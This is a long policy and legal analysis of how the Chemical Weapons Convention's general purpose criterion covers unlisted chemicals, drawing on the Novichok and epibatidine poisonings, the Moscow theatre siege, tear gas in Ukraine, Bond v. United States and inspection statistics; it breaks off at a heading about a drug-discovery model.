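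The case for listing families of chemicals is that small changes to a molecule often leave its effect intact. If a schedule lists only single compounds, a chemist or a generative model can design a close variant that it doesn't cover. An entry that defines a shared core and the variations it covers applies to thousands of compounds at once, including ones that nobody has made. Such an entry burdens industry little when the whole family has no peaceful use, and the OPCW's scientific advisers reportedly found none for the Novichoks.

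That condition is harder to meet as the family gets wider. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no peaceful use, and drafters cannot easily show this for compounds that exist only on paper. They also cannot be sure that the members are dangerous. Even for the Novichoks, Costanzi and Koblentz mention computational studies whose results do not match the very high toxicity Mirzayanov reported. When the evidence is thin, as with the fifth part of Russia's proposal, governments argue about whether the group belongs on the list, and the argument delays the entries that everyone accepts. Before the vote, the US Commerce Department also asked companies whether the proposed additions would interfere with legitimate business, a sensible question that takes longer to answer as the entry grows.

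Listing a family of chemicals also raises the worry that kept the Novichoks off the list in the first place, because the entry publicly describes where to find dangerous molecules. For agents already described in a published book, listing reveals little. But if a government learned of a new agent that only one foreign laboratory knew how to make, it would face the dilemma of 1993 again, and it might reasonably decide to stay silent.

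The most basic limit of listing chemicals by family is that a family has to be known before anyone can list it. Carbamates interfere with the same enzyme as Novichoks, but an entry based on the structure of a Novichok would not have included them. An entry that banned every chemical that blocks this enzyme would also cover common insecticides and several medicines, including drugs for dementia. The drafters would then have to exempt these according to their use, which is what the general purpose criterion already does.

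Family entries are still worth having for agents whose chemistry is public, because they take little effort to add and members would not need a new amendment for each variant. But they would not have covered epibatidine, the poison that five governments say killed Navalny.

### Epibatidine, February 2024

On 16 February 2024, Russia's prison service announced that Navalny had died in custody. Russia attributed the death to natural causes. Almost exactly two years later, the *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026) reported that the five countries' national laboratories had found epibatidine in samples from his body.

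Epibatidine is a toxin found in the skin of certain South American frogs. Laboratories have been able to make it since the 1990s, when researchers hoped it would lead to new painkillers. They gave up on it as a medicine because a useful dose was too close to a dangerous one, as Arias explained in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). It is unrelated to the Novichoks and is not on any schedule.

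The circumstances point strongly to the Russian state. Navalny was in a remote Russian penal colony, where the authorities controlled his food, his medicine and everyone who came near him. The toxin does not occur naturally in Russia, and the Czech Republic (2026) told the Executive Council that there was no plausible innocent explanation for its presence. Russia's representatives blamed Western secret services, according to Korczynski, but a foreign service would have had to get past those controls to poison him.

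The laboratory work is harder for outsiders to judge, because the five governments gave their conclusion without measurements and did not explain how they obtained the samples. In 2018 and 2020, laboratories designated by the OPCW had checked the national findings. In March 2026 Arias was still referring to the toxin as "reportedly identified". Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* noted that it was unclear whether the governments had anything beyond the analyses, such as intelligence about a secret programme to produce the toxin. Five governments' public commitment to the same result is considerable evidence, but other chemists cannot examine it as they could a laboratory report.

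Korczynski went further and told the Council that the death revealed "a second, undeclared chemical weapons programme" alongside the Novichoks. A single poisoning cannot establish that, because it shows only that somebody had one dose, which could have come from a small laboratory. The European Union's later sanctions on named researchers suggest that the governments know more than they have published.

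### One toxin, two treaties

Russia denied the poisoning. Its representative to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, also argued that the organisation should not discuss epibatidine or similar toxins because the Biological Weapons Convention covers them. Meduza's *Russia formally rejects Navalny poisoning allegations* reported his argument in February 2026.

At first glance, it might seem that the Chemical Weapons Convention should leave toxins to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The 1972 treaty's main prohibition expressly includes toxins, whatever their origin or method of production, so it also covers a synthetic copy of a frog toxin. Its parties have repeatedly affirmed that using a toxin as a weapon violates the treaty.

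The text of the Chemical Weapons Convention rules this out. Article II covers toxic chemicals whatever their origin, and a toxin is a chemical that an organism makes. Arias gave this answer to the five governments on 2 March 2026 and repeated it to the Executive Council eight days later. He said that it doesn't matter whether the poison came from an animal or a laboratory, and that the chemical and biological treaties can both apply.

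He also pointed to ricin and saxitoxin, two toxins from living organisms that have been on Schedule 1 since the treaty was written. Russia ratified the treaty with both listed. Their listing would make no sense if toxins were outside the OPCW's remit. The drafters clearly expected the chemical and biological treaties to overlap, because Article XIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides that nothing in the convention weakens a state's obligations under the biological treaty.

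Russia's legal argument is therefore very weak. Even if it were right, the poisoning would still have been illegal, because the biological treaty also prohibits toxin weapons. But it would have changed how other states could seek answers. *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (Barry de Vries, Lieber Institute, 2026) explains the difference. The biological treaty has no verification provisions, so a state that suspects a breach can only propose voluntary consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The chemical treaty has the OPCW, a duty to answer questions, and a right to demand an inspection. The five governments accused Russia of breaching both treaties but took the case only to the OPCW in The Hague.

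The general purpose criterion made this choice possible. If the chemical treaty had covered only listed substances, Russia could have said truthfully that epibatidine was not listed, and the case would have gone to a treaty that has no body to investigate violations.

### What the members have done since

On 5 March 2026 the five governments used a stronger version of the procedure that the 45 states had used in 2021. They asked the Executive Council to obtain an explanation from Russia, and the chairman forwarded the request the same day (OPCW, *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council*, 2026). Canada (2026) was among the states that backed them. Russia replied by letter on 13 March, the last day of the Council's session (OPCW, *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation*, 2026). The Council decided to "remain seized of the matter", meaning that it kept the item open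 and took no further step. France followed up on Russia's reply with another letter on 4 May (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026).

The treaty also lets any member that suspects another of a breach request a challenge inspection of a site in that state. De Vries notes that states have been hesitant to request these inspections even in cases of alleged chemical weapons use, and that in Syria they set up special missions instead. Inspectors who reached a Russian prison two years after a death might find very little anyway.

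The OPCW also has no standing body that could name the culprit. The team that attributed the attack on Douma has a mandate only for Syria. In March 2026, Arias reminded the Council that an independent system for identifying perpetrators in any other country would need a new decision by the member states in each case. He was discussing Ukraine, but the same limit applies to Navalny's death.

The penalties so far have come from outside the treaty. On 3 July 2026 the EU sanctioned six Russian scientists and military researchers it linked to the development of chemical weapons, particularly epibatidine, according to Центр журналистских расследований's *Евросоюз ввел санкции против шести россиян, причастных к смерти Навального* (2026). Britain sanctioned two research staff, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*. Such sanctions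 freeze assets and restrict travel, and do not require a finding by the OPCW.

In November 2026 Russia failed to win a seat on the Executive Council. It received 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, according to УНН's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). The result is weak evidence of a reaction to epibatidine, because it was Russia's fourth defeat in a row and the first came in November 2023, when Navalny was still alive.

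### What the criterion secured, and what being unlisted cost

In all three poisonings the agent was illegal from the start. Governments could call Salisbury a breach before the 2019 amendment, and they can call the epibatidine poisoning one now without amending anything. Russia has disputed the facts each time and, in the last case, also the choice of forum. It has not tried to defend any of the poisonings as a permitted use of an unlisted chemical, and it is hard to see how it could.

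One practical effect of leaving a chemical off the schedules is that less of the work done with it has to be declared. The Convention has two duties to declare. The first covers chemical weapons and the plants that make them. It follows the general purpose criterion, so a state that held Novichoks as weapons had to declare them in 1997 whether or not they were on a list. Britain relied on this duty in 2018 when it complained that Russia had for years failed to declare its development programmes. The second duty covers legitimate work, such as testing protective equipment or medical research, and applies mainly to scheduled chemicals. Until June 2020, a laboratory could therefore study Novichoks for defence without telling the OPCW.

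Listing a chemical therefore mainly reveals the activities of states that obey the rules. A government running a secret assassination programme is already violating the ban on chemical weapons and is unlikely to declare its work. Listing still helps indirectly against such a government, because once honest laboratories have declared their work, an undeclared one is much more suspicious if it is discovered.

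Members must describe in their declarations the facilities that produce or hold the newly scheduled agents, open those facilities to OPCW inspectors, and announce each year's planned activities in advance. But the rules exempt laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. The negotiators designed the system to find arsenals, which are measured in tonnes, so routine inspection would not reliably prevent the poisoning of one person even if every relevant agent were scheduled.

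The gap is clearer in trade controls. A member may send a Schedule 1 chemical only to another member, only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and normally only after giving the OPCW 30 days' notice. These rules don't apply to unscheduled chemicals. The general ban on helping anyone acquire chemical weapons still applies, and governments can add any chemical to their own export lists. But customs officers need the names of the chemicals to look for, and a shipment of epibatidine labelled for pain research would look like many other parcels of laboratory chemicals.

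The most serious effect of leaving a chemical off the schedules may be that laboratories are less ready to identify it. Chemists usually identify a substance by comparing its measurements with those of a known sample, and the OPCW keeps such measurements for its inspectors in the Central Analytical Database. Costanzi and Koblentz wrote in 2020 that the database still had to be updated for the new schedule entries, and that inspectors and designated laboratories also had to be prepared. Kelle cites decisions to add data on these chemicals from March 2021 and March 2022, three and four years after the Salisbury poisoning.

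National laboratories partly made up for this. Britain named the Salisbury agent in eight days, very probably because Western governments had secretly studied Novichoks for decades. Germany took less than two weeks in 2020. With epibatidine, two years passed between the death and the announcement. The comparison is weak evidence of how quickly laboratories can work, because the governments have not said how they divided that time between obtaining samples, analysing them and deciding to go public. A country without such laboratories depends on the OPCW or its allies to recognise an unlisted poison.

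Adding epibatidine to Schedule 1 would be the obvious and justifiable next step, since it has almost no medical use. Listing it would improve the library and the trade controls for that toxin. De Vries points out that many other toxins are also missing from the schedules, and listing them all would put much ordinary biology and drug research under rules written for nerve gas.

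## Incapacitating drugs and tear gas: disputes over permitted purposes

The disputes over Douma, Salisbury and Navalny were mainly about facts. In disputes over the use of toxic chemicals in law enforcement, governments largely agree on what happened but not on whether it was legal. The treaty permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" but does not define law enforcement.

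### The Moscow theatre siege

On the evening of 23 October 2002, more than 40 armed Chechen separatists seized the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow and took over 900 people hostage. They rigged the building with explosives, placed eighteen suicide bombers among the hostages and demanded that Russia withdraw its troops from Chechnya. This account follows the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), a case brought by survivors and victims' relatives.

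Early on 26 October, Russian security forces pumped a narcotic gas into the auditorium through the ventilation system. Within minutes the attackers who controlled the explosives had passed out. A special squad then stormed the building and shot most of the suicide bombers while they were unconscious. More than 730 hostages survived.

By the end of the year, investigators had counted 129 dead hostages, at least three of them from gunshot wounds. Other official counts differ because agencies used different methods and some hospitals and morgues did not record the cause of death. *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons* (Valenzuela-Tapia, Quintul and colleagues, 2025) attributes 123 hostage deaths to the gas.

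Some of these people might have lived if the rescue had gone better. The relatives said rescuers laid unconscious hostages on their backs in near-freezing weather, and that some choked. They also said hospital staff did not know what the gas was. The government replied that it had sent 458 ambulance teams and its officers had injected an antidote inside the theatre. But its crisis team had asked hospitals to prepare for gunshot and blast wounds.

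In court, the government described the gas only as a compound "of a general narcotic action". Russia had earlier said the gas consisted of derivatives of fentanyl, an opioid painkiller, and a British laboratory supported this in 2012. Russia also argued that these drugs were not lethal and that the Convention therefore did not prohibit them.

The treaty's text contradicts that argument, because it defines toxic chemicals to include any that cause temporary incapacitation. The gas was therefore a chemical weapon unless its use qualified as law enforcement. Ending a hostage crisis in the capital looks like police work, and Moscow's prosecutors opened a criminal case for terrorism and hostage-taking on the first day. It is less clear whether this type of chemical fits that purpose, because an anaesthetist adjusts the dose for each patient and watches their breathing, which nobody can do for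 900 people in a dark hall.

In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had not violated the right to life by deciding to use the gas, but had violated it in other ways. According to Courthouse News' *Russia Bungled Response to Moscow Hostage Crisis*, the court ordered Russia to pay $1.6 million for mishandling the rescue. The ruling does not settle whether the gas was a chemical weapon, because a human rights court can weigh the force a state used against the lives at risk, but the Chemical Weapons Convention has no exception for a weapon that saves more people than it kills.

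### Competing readings of "law enforcement"

On the narrowest reading of the treaty, police may use only riot control agents such as tear gas. The treaty defines these as unscheduled chemicals that quickly irritate the senses or disable people, with effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes this view, according to slides by Dando (2020), a specialist in chemical and biological arms control. One argument for it is that riot control agents are the only police chemicals that the treaty defines and requires members to declare, and these provisions would achieve little if police could also use undeclared drugs.

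A broader reading relies on the word "including", which suggests that riot control is only one example of law enforcement. If the drafters had wanted to allow only riot control, they could have written just "riot control". Some countries also execute prisoners by lethal injection, and the narrow reading would seem to make those drugs chemical weapons. Under the broader reading, the types and quantities test still rules out nerve gas, but a government could argue that a sedative meets it.

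Russia went further in its *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021), arguing that no international agreement defines "law enforcement purposes" and that they are therefore "a sovereign and strictly internal affair of each State". This argument would defeat the general purpose criterion, because a government accused of holding a chemical weapon could define its own purpose as permitted.

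CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings, notes that the Convention's ambiguous terms "are not there by accident". Vague wording presumably let governments that disagreed about police chemicals sign the same treaty. The broader reading seems stronger to an outsider on the wording alone, but the narrow one fits the treaty's aim better because of what the broader reading would let a state prepare.

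If policing with a sleeping gas is a permitted purpose, the state may also pay chemists to develop the gas, test ways of spreading it, and keep a stock. An army would need to do the same things to prepare to use the gas in war. Russia's security forces had enough gas ready within three days of the hostage-taking, so somebody must have developed it beforehand. The drug was neither on the convention's schedules nor a riot control agent, so Russia had no clear duty to declare it.

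An inspector who found the stock would therefore have had trouble telling a police programme from a military one, although none of this proves that Russia intended to use the gas in war. An AI rule that exempts vetted defenders and researchers could create the same difficulty.

Interest in such drugs extended beyond Russia. Russia's 2021 paper cites a 2000 Pennsylvania State University study that assessed sedatives, anaesthetics and other drugs as possible "calmatives" for non-lethal weapons. The paper acknowledges that since 2013 the United States has officially denied developing, producing, stockpiling or using incapacitating chemicals.

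### The 2021 decision

Switzerland first formally raised the issue of incapacitating drugs at the OPCW in 2008, six years after the siege. Its ambassador described the campaign in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn* (2021). Australia joined as a leading advocate in 2014, and the United States later helped turn the campaign into a draft decision. A joint paper circulated by the OPCW (2018) warned that such drugs "pose a serious challenge for the Convention".

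By then the organisation's scientific advisers considered the technical discussion exhausted and saw no value in returning to it. Governments took three more years to act. In *Biological and Chemical Security After COVID-19* (January 2021), Shang, Novossiolova and colleagues urged them to adopt national moratoria on these weapons in the meantime.

The full conference of members adopted the decision on 1 December 2021. It covers drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl, when they are released as an aerosol, meaning fine particles or droplets in the air. According to the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), this use "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The text repeats the types and quantities test and cites the scientific advisers, who think such aerosols have a very low safety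 margin because they spread unevenly, people react differently to the same dose, and police need them to work quickly.

The OPCW conference report (2021) records 85 votes in favour, 10 against and 33 abstentions. Belarus, Bolivia, Cambodia, China, Iran, Laos, Nicaragua, Russia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe voted against. India, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa were among those that abstained.

Quinn (2021) explains that such decisions need two thirds of the members present and voting. Members who abstain do not count as voting, so the decision passed easily. If they had counted, it would have needed 86 votes, one more than it received.

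Many governments abstained for reasons other than support for using sleeping gas. Jakob's *Chemical arms control and disarmament* reports that several were unhappy with the process or objected to deciding by vote instead of by consensus. The State of Palestine (2021), for instance, explained that it had abstained on principle and did not oppose efforts to ban the practice.

Russia made the fullest case against the decision, with arguments of varying quality. One was that the decision named no chemicals. In Shulgin (2021), *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, Russia's representative told the Executive Council that the treaty already named its chemical weapons, such as sarin and mustard, and that its annex gave no grounds for adding these drugs. This argument wrongly treats the schedules in the annex as the definition of a chemical weapon.

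Russia's objection that the decision was vague was stronger. The decision does not define what counts as a drug that acts on the central nervous system, and Russia noted in its paper that almost anything affecting the body involves the nerves. The preamble helps a little by describing chemicals that act "primarily" on that system and have effects beyond temporary irritation. That description clearly covers fentanyl, but governments could still disagree about less familiar drugs.

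Russia also warned of harm to medicine and trade. Its paper mentioned hundreds of thousands of compounds in commercial production, and its representative later told TASS that about 10,000 substances could be affected. Neither figure matters much, because the decision concerns only one use of these drugs and leaves medical and agricultural uses alone. Shulgin also suggested that the decision would turn a hospital's anaesthetic equipment into a chemical weapon, but the clause he was criticising applies only to devices "specifically designed to cause death or other harm".

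The strongest legal objection was that the majority had amended the treaty without following its amendment procedure. If the law enforcement exception originally allowed these aerosols, the conference could not remove that permission by a vote. Switzerland and South Korea replied that the decision created no new obligations and only clarified existing ones. This is a reasonable defence, since the types and quantities test already required members to judge which chemicals suit police work. But it also limits the decision's effect, because a government that never accepted this interpretation can maintain that it has no obligation to follow it. Russia and Iran explicitly dissociated themselves from the decision.

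Finally, Russia argued that police have no alternative to an inhaled drug when they must disable terrorists quickly and reversibly. The theatre siege supports the claim about speed, because the gas stopped the bombers within minutes. But the effect was not reversible for the well over a hundred hostages whom the gas killed.

The decision does not mention drugs that police might deliver by dart or in food, or aerosols that act on another part of the body. The Red Cross told the conference that nobody should take this silence as permission. The members also based the decision on "the current state of scientific and technological progress" and asked the scientific advisers to keep reviewing the subject. If chemists developed a drug with a much wider safety margin, a government could ask the members to reconsider.

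Even so, the decision, which came 19 years after the siege, makes it harder to present a weapons programme as police work. Aerosol use is no longer an accepted police purpose, so neither is developing or stockpiling a drug for that use. The US State Department said that countries could no longer hide offensive work on these aerosols "under the guise" of law enforcement, according to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. A state could still describe its laboratory work as medical research or protection against chemical weapons, both of which remain permitted.

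### Tear gas in the trenches

The Convention is much clearer about riot control agents. Police may use them, but each member agrees "not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare". The treaty therefore allows a police officer to fire a tear gas grenade at rioters but prohibits a soldier from dropping the same grenade into an enemy trench.

There are two reasons to forbid soldiers to use tear gas even though police use it on civilians. Tear gas can drive soldiers out of cover and into gunfire, so it can contribute to deaths even when the gas itself kills nobody. Soldiers under attack also cannot immediately tell tear gas from a deadlier chemical, and their commanders might retaliate with one.

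Some cases are still borderline because the treaty does not define "method of warfare" either. An army that occupies a town usually has to police it too, and its troops might use tear gas on a crowd that includes enemy fighters. The list of riot control agents is also unsettled. Russia's 2021 paper cites a finding by the OPCW's scientific advisers that only 17 of 59 chemicals declared as riot control agents met the treaty's definition.

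The accusations from Ukraine do not depend on these borderline cases. In 2024 the OPCW confirmed that CS, a common tear gas, had been used in Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The laboratory analysis could not show who had used it, so Ukraine ran its own investigation with the OPCW's help.

In November 2026, at Ukraine's request, the OPCW circulated a 79-page report that blames Russian troops for using CS, a tear gas. The report concerns an attack on Ukrainian positions near Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region, on 20 September 2024, according to Ukrinform's *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS*.

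Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, reports that the OPCW found that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met OPCW standards. That makes tampering with the samples less likely, but it is not an OPCW finding that Russia was responsible. Ukraine is a party to the war, so its conclusion carries less weight than an independent one.

Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, dismissed the report, claiming that it relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. He also said that Russia regularly gives the OPCW evidence of Ukrainian forces using toxic chemicals, according to RIA Novosti. In an earlier letter to the United Nations, the Russian Federation (2024) also accused Ukraine of "provocations" with toxic chemicals and riot control agents.

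In a 2021 paper, Russia accepts that the Convention "explicitly prohibits" using tear gas in battle. Because this rule is clearer, the dispute is only about who did what, as in Douma and Salisbury.

More than 30 countries and the European Union responded to Ukraine's report with a joint statement demanding an end to the use of toxic chemicals, and of riot control agents "as a method of warfare in Ukraine" (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*). Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases of Russian forces using chemical munitions, according to УНН. The report on one of these cases, in Illinka, came out almost 26 months after the attack.

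## Bond v. United States: the criterion in national law

The Convention binds states, so it does not by itself make anyone a criminal. A chemist who sells nerve agent to a militia will normally go to prison only if some country's law forbids the sale. Article VII therefore requires every member to ban people under its authority from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, to punish those who break the ban, and to apply it to its own citizens abroad. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, a guide for governments, explains that members must then tell the OPCW what measures they have taken. The general purpose criterion's effectiveness against private poisoners depends on how legislatures wrote it into national law and how courts interpret those laws.

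### Two copies of the definition

Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* follows the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon, including the exception for permitted purposes, and does not limit it to a list of chemicals. The Act makes it a crime to use, develop, produce, possess or transfer a chemical weapon, or to make military preparations to use one.

Parliament changed one detail. The Convention requires the type and quantity of a chemical to fit the permitted purpose, whatever the holder intends, while the Act tells a court to take types and quantities "into account" when it decides what the holder intended. Someone who kept far more poison than their sincere and peaceful purpose required would fail the treaty's test but might have a defence in a British court. This is a sensible change for a criminal statute, since prison is a harsh penalty for keeping too much of a chemical without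 meaning harm.

The American statute is closer to the treaty. Section 229 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 makes it illegal to knowingly make, possess, transfer, use or threaten to use a chemical weapon, and it keeps the treaty's separate condition on type and quantity. Congress also specified that executions count as law enforcement and that the ban does not cover pepper spray for self-defence. Neither Congress nor Parliament set a minimum level of harm.

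### Poison on a doorknob

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her husband had made another woman, Myrlinda Haynes, pregnant. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Bond v. United States* (2014), Bond went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread two toxic chemicals on her car door, mailbox and doorknob. She wanted to give Haynes a rash and did not intend to kill her. Haynes could see the chemicals and nearly always avoided them. Her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water.

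Federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* recounts. The prosecutors had a simple case on the text of the statute. Both substances counted as toxic chemicals because they could injure people, or kill them in a large enough dose, and revenge is not a permitted purpose. It didn't matter that neither chemical was on the Convention's schedules.

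According to a post from Marquette University Law School, Bond's lawyers argued first that she had not used the chemicals as "chemical weapons" in the sense of the statute, and second that Congress had no power to pass such a law, because the US Constitution leaves ordinary crime to the individual states. To accept the second argument, the Court would have had to overrule an old precedent that lets Congress carry out treaties without regard to that limit.

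All nine justices voted to reverse the judgment against Bond, but they disagreed sharply about why. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, held that the statute did not cover what she did. He argued that nobody would ordinarily call these chemicals, used in this way, chemical weapons. The government's reading would turn a law about war, assassination and terrorism into "a massive federal anti-poisoning regime" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin and Dana), while preventing chemical warfare "does not require the Federal Government to reach into the kitchen cupboard". Pennsylvania could already prosecute an assault like Bond's, and the majority saw no sign that Congress had meant to take over such cases.

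Justice Scalia thought the statute plainly covered Bond's conduct. Congress had defined "chemical weapon", so in his view the phrase's everyday meaning did not matter. He accused the majority of finding the text unclear only because it disliked the consequences. *ABA Journal's Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS says* quotes his parody of the majority's rule: "Whatever has improbably broad, deeply serious, and apparently unnecessary consequences … is ambiguous!" He voted for Bond because he thought the law was unconstitutional. Justices Thomas and Alito also thought that the law covered her conduct and that Congress had exceeded its powers.

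Scalia's reading fits the statute's words better. A definition is meant to replace a term's ordinary meaning, and this one covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use to hurt people. But his constitutional argument would have damaged the criterion more than the majority's ruling did. If two more justices had joined him and his two colleagues, the Court might have struck down much of the American law that copies the criterion. The majority kept the law in force by reading it narrowly. It also declined to interpret the Convention itself, so the ruling did not change the United States' obligations to other members.

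### Fair warning and new agents

People should be able to find out in advance what the criminal law forbids, a principle lawyers call fair warning. Scalia's reading gives them a clear rule against hurting anyone with a toxic chemical, but few people would guess how serious the crime is. The definition includes harm to animals, so a man who leaves poison out for a neighbour's barking dog would be using a chemical weapon. Prosecutors would have to decide who deserved the charge, and their choices would be hard to predict.

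The majority's reading excludes the man with the dog but does not draw a clear line. The majority considered the chemicals, how Bond used them and the small scale of the harm, but did not settle how much each factor counts. Scalia complained that people would now have to weigh all the circumstances to know whether they had committed a felony. His complaint is fair, but the uncertainty mainly affects people who are already poisoning someone, and a chemist doing honest research is safe under either reading.

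For new agents, Scalia's reading is clearly stronger. Like the treaty, it depends only on toxicity and purpose. The majority relied on what people ordinarily call a chemical weapon, and most people think of mustard gas or sarin. They would not think of a molecule that a laboratory made last month, and few would have thought of epibatidine before 2026.

A court following the majority could still convict someone who killed with a new agent, because the majority counted assassination and terrorism among the statute's core concerns. The case would be harder if the police found a small amount of an unfamiliar compound that nobody had used yet. With no attack to examine and no reputation for the chemical, the judges would have to decide whether the compound was the sort of thing Congress had in mind.

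### Severity and intent

Congress could have avoided much of this by writing a severity limit into the statute. The limit would work better if it depended on the harm that the person intended or knowingly risked with the amount they had, rather than on the harm that occurred or on toxicity alone. A limit based on the harm that occurred could miss a failed nerve agent attack that injured nobody, while one based on toxicity could still cover Bond, whose chemicals were potentially lethal. Death or lasting injury would be a reasonable minimum for a chemical weapons charge, and ordinary assault law could deal with less serious cases.

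Some AI statutes express severity as a number of deaths or an amount of damage. A number makes it clearer in advance what the law covers, but it would work badly for chemical weapons. The Novichok in Salisbury and Amesbury killed one person, so even a threshold of ten deaths would have excluded it. A severity limit for poisons would also need an exception for large-scale temporary incapacitation, or it would exclude the sleeping gases that the treaty deliberately covers.

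Requiring proof of intent protects the manager of a waterworks and the supplier who does not know what a customer is planning, though it would not have helped Bond, who meant to hurt Haynes. Meselson and Robinson (2004), in *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons*, showed how a criminal law could combine such protection with the general purpose criterion. Their draft copied the treaty's definition but punished only those who acted "knowingly". It also gave a defence to anyone who "reasonably believed" that the law allowed what they did. Acting under orders or in an official capacity was no defence.

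Even then, Meselson and Robinson suggested that negotiators might need to adjust the text to make it practical as criminal law and to better protect legitimate work. A definition that works well for disputes between governments may be too loose for a criminal trial, where a person can go to prison.

Their main aim was to close a gap in jurisdiction. The Convention does not require a member to prosecute a foreigner on its territory who committed a chemical weapons offence elsewhere, and it has no rules on extradition. The draft would have required the member to prosecute or extradite such a person. The Netherlands presented the idea to a European Union working group in January 2002, and Britain supported it, but governments never turned it into a treaty. The Convention therefore does not oblige a country to try a foreign general living there who ordered chlorine attacks in Syria.

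### How many states have the laws

The OPCW asks members every year which laws they have passed. The figures below are from its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) and its more detailed *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). They are as of 31 July 2025, when the treaty had 193 members.

| What national law contains | States reporting it in full |
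| --- | --- |
| A ban on chemical weapons | 153 |
| Criminal penalties for breaking that ban | 150 |
| The treaty's definition of a chemical weapon | 148 |
| The treaty's definition of a toxic chemical | 143 |
| The treaty's list of permitted purposes | 139 |
| Application to citizens abroad | 132 |
| All the basic measures that every member needs | 130 |
| The changes to Schedule 1 that took effect in 2020 | 82 |

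Twenty-eight years after the treaty came into force, about two thirds of its members have adequate laws by the OPCW's standard. Another 36 have some of the basic measures. The remaining 27 have no such law or have not reported one. They include Libya and Syria, which both once declared chemical weapons stockpiles.

The OPCW does not count how many states cover unscheduled chemicals. The best guide is the number that have copied both the definition of a toxic chemical and the list of permitted purposes. A law must include both to reproduce the criterion, so at most 139 states have copied it in full. Coverage may be slightly higher, because some countries' laws adopt the definitions in any treaty the country has joined.

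The criterion also helps when governments are slow to update their lists. At least 61 states have the full definition of a toxic chemical but have not reported updating their lists with the Novichoks and other agents added to Schedule 1 in 2020. Where those states also ban chemical weapons, a Novichok intended for murder is already illegal, even if it is missing from the national list that officials use for licences and trade.

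These numbers come from governments and show whether laws exist, not whether they are enforced. Only 136 states answered the OPCW's latest request, so some entries repeat older information. Russia reports a complete set of basic measures, yet nobody has stood trial there for poisoning Navalny.

### Inspecting plants that make unscheduled chemicals

Criminal law usually operates after someone has done something suspicious, while inspection is supposed to work earlier. The Convention's inspectors also visit plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, because the same equipment might be able to make a weapon.

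The treaty's verification annex covers such a plant site if it made more than 200 tonnes of these chemicals in the previous year. A plant must also be declared if it made more than 30 tonnes of any single one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements common in chemical weapons. The declaration gives the site's main activities and roughly how much it makes, but does not have to name each chemical.

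Under the annex, inspectors check that the plant's activities match its declaration and, in particular, that it is not making any Schedule 1 chemical. So even at plants chosen because they make unscheduled chemicals, inspectors mainly look for scheduled ones. A new agent would not necessarily contradict anything in the plant's declaration.

Inspectors also visit very few of these sites. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 4,441 plant sites of this kind that were open to inspection, and inspectors visited 137, or 3 percent. At that rate, they would visit the average site once every 32 years. They visited 39 percent of Schedule 1 facilities and 18 percent of Schedule 2 sites. Sites making unscheduled chemicals already accounted for more than two thirds of the year's 200 industry inspections, so moving inspections from other sites could not raise their coverage much.

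Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, and Britain wants to restore that number, according to Rampling. If all 41 extra inspections went to plants making unscheduled chemicals, the average wait for one would still be about 25 years.

On most visits, inspectors check records and equipment and do not test chemicals. They took and analysed samples at only 6 of the 200 industry inspections in 2024. For tests on site, they rely on the OPCW's database. At the end of that year it held mass spectrometry data on 4,711 chemicals, 14 more than a year earlier, and it would probably not include a newly invented agent.

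A challenge inspection could reach a laboratory too small to declare, but by October 2025 no member had ever requested one, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025). National authorities therefore have to find small producers themselves. In March 2026 the OPCW's Director-General told the Executive Council that a member's duties include being able to investigate the alleged use of chemicals as weapons. Such an investigation starts after the alleged use, when someone may already have died.

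A purpose test can prevent harm only if someone who sees the chemical before it is used has a reason to ask what it is for and the authority to act on the answer. Hardly anyone in Bond's case had both. She stole one of her chemicals from her employer, a chemical manufacturer, and ordered the other from Amazon, where the sale would have looked like any other. Haynes repeatedly called the local police, who took no action and eventually told her to try the post office, because some of the powder was on her mailbox. Postal inspectors put up cameras and filmed Bond stealing an envelope and putting one of the chemicals in the exhaust of Haynes's car.

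## The drug-discovery model that generated toxic molecules

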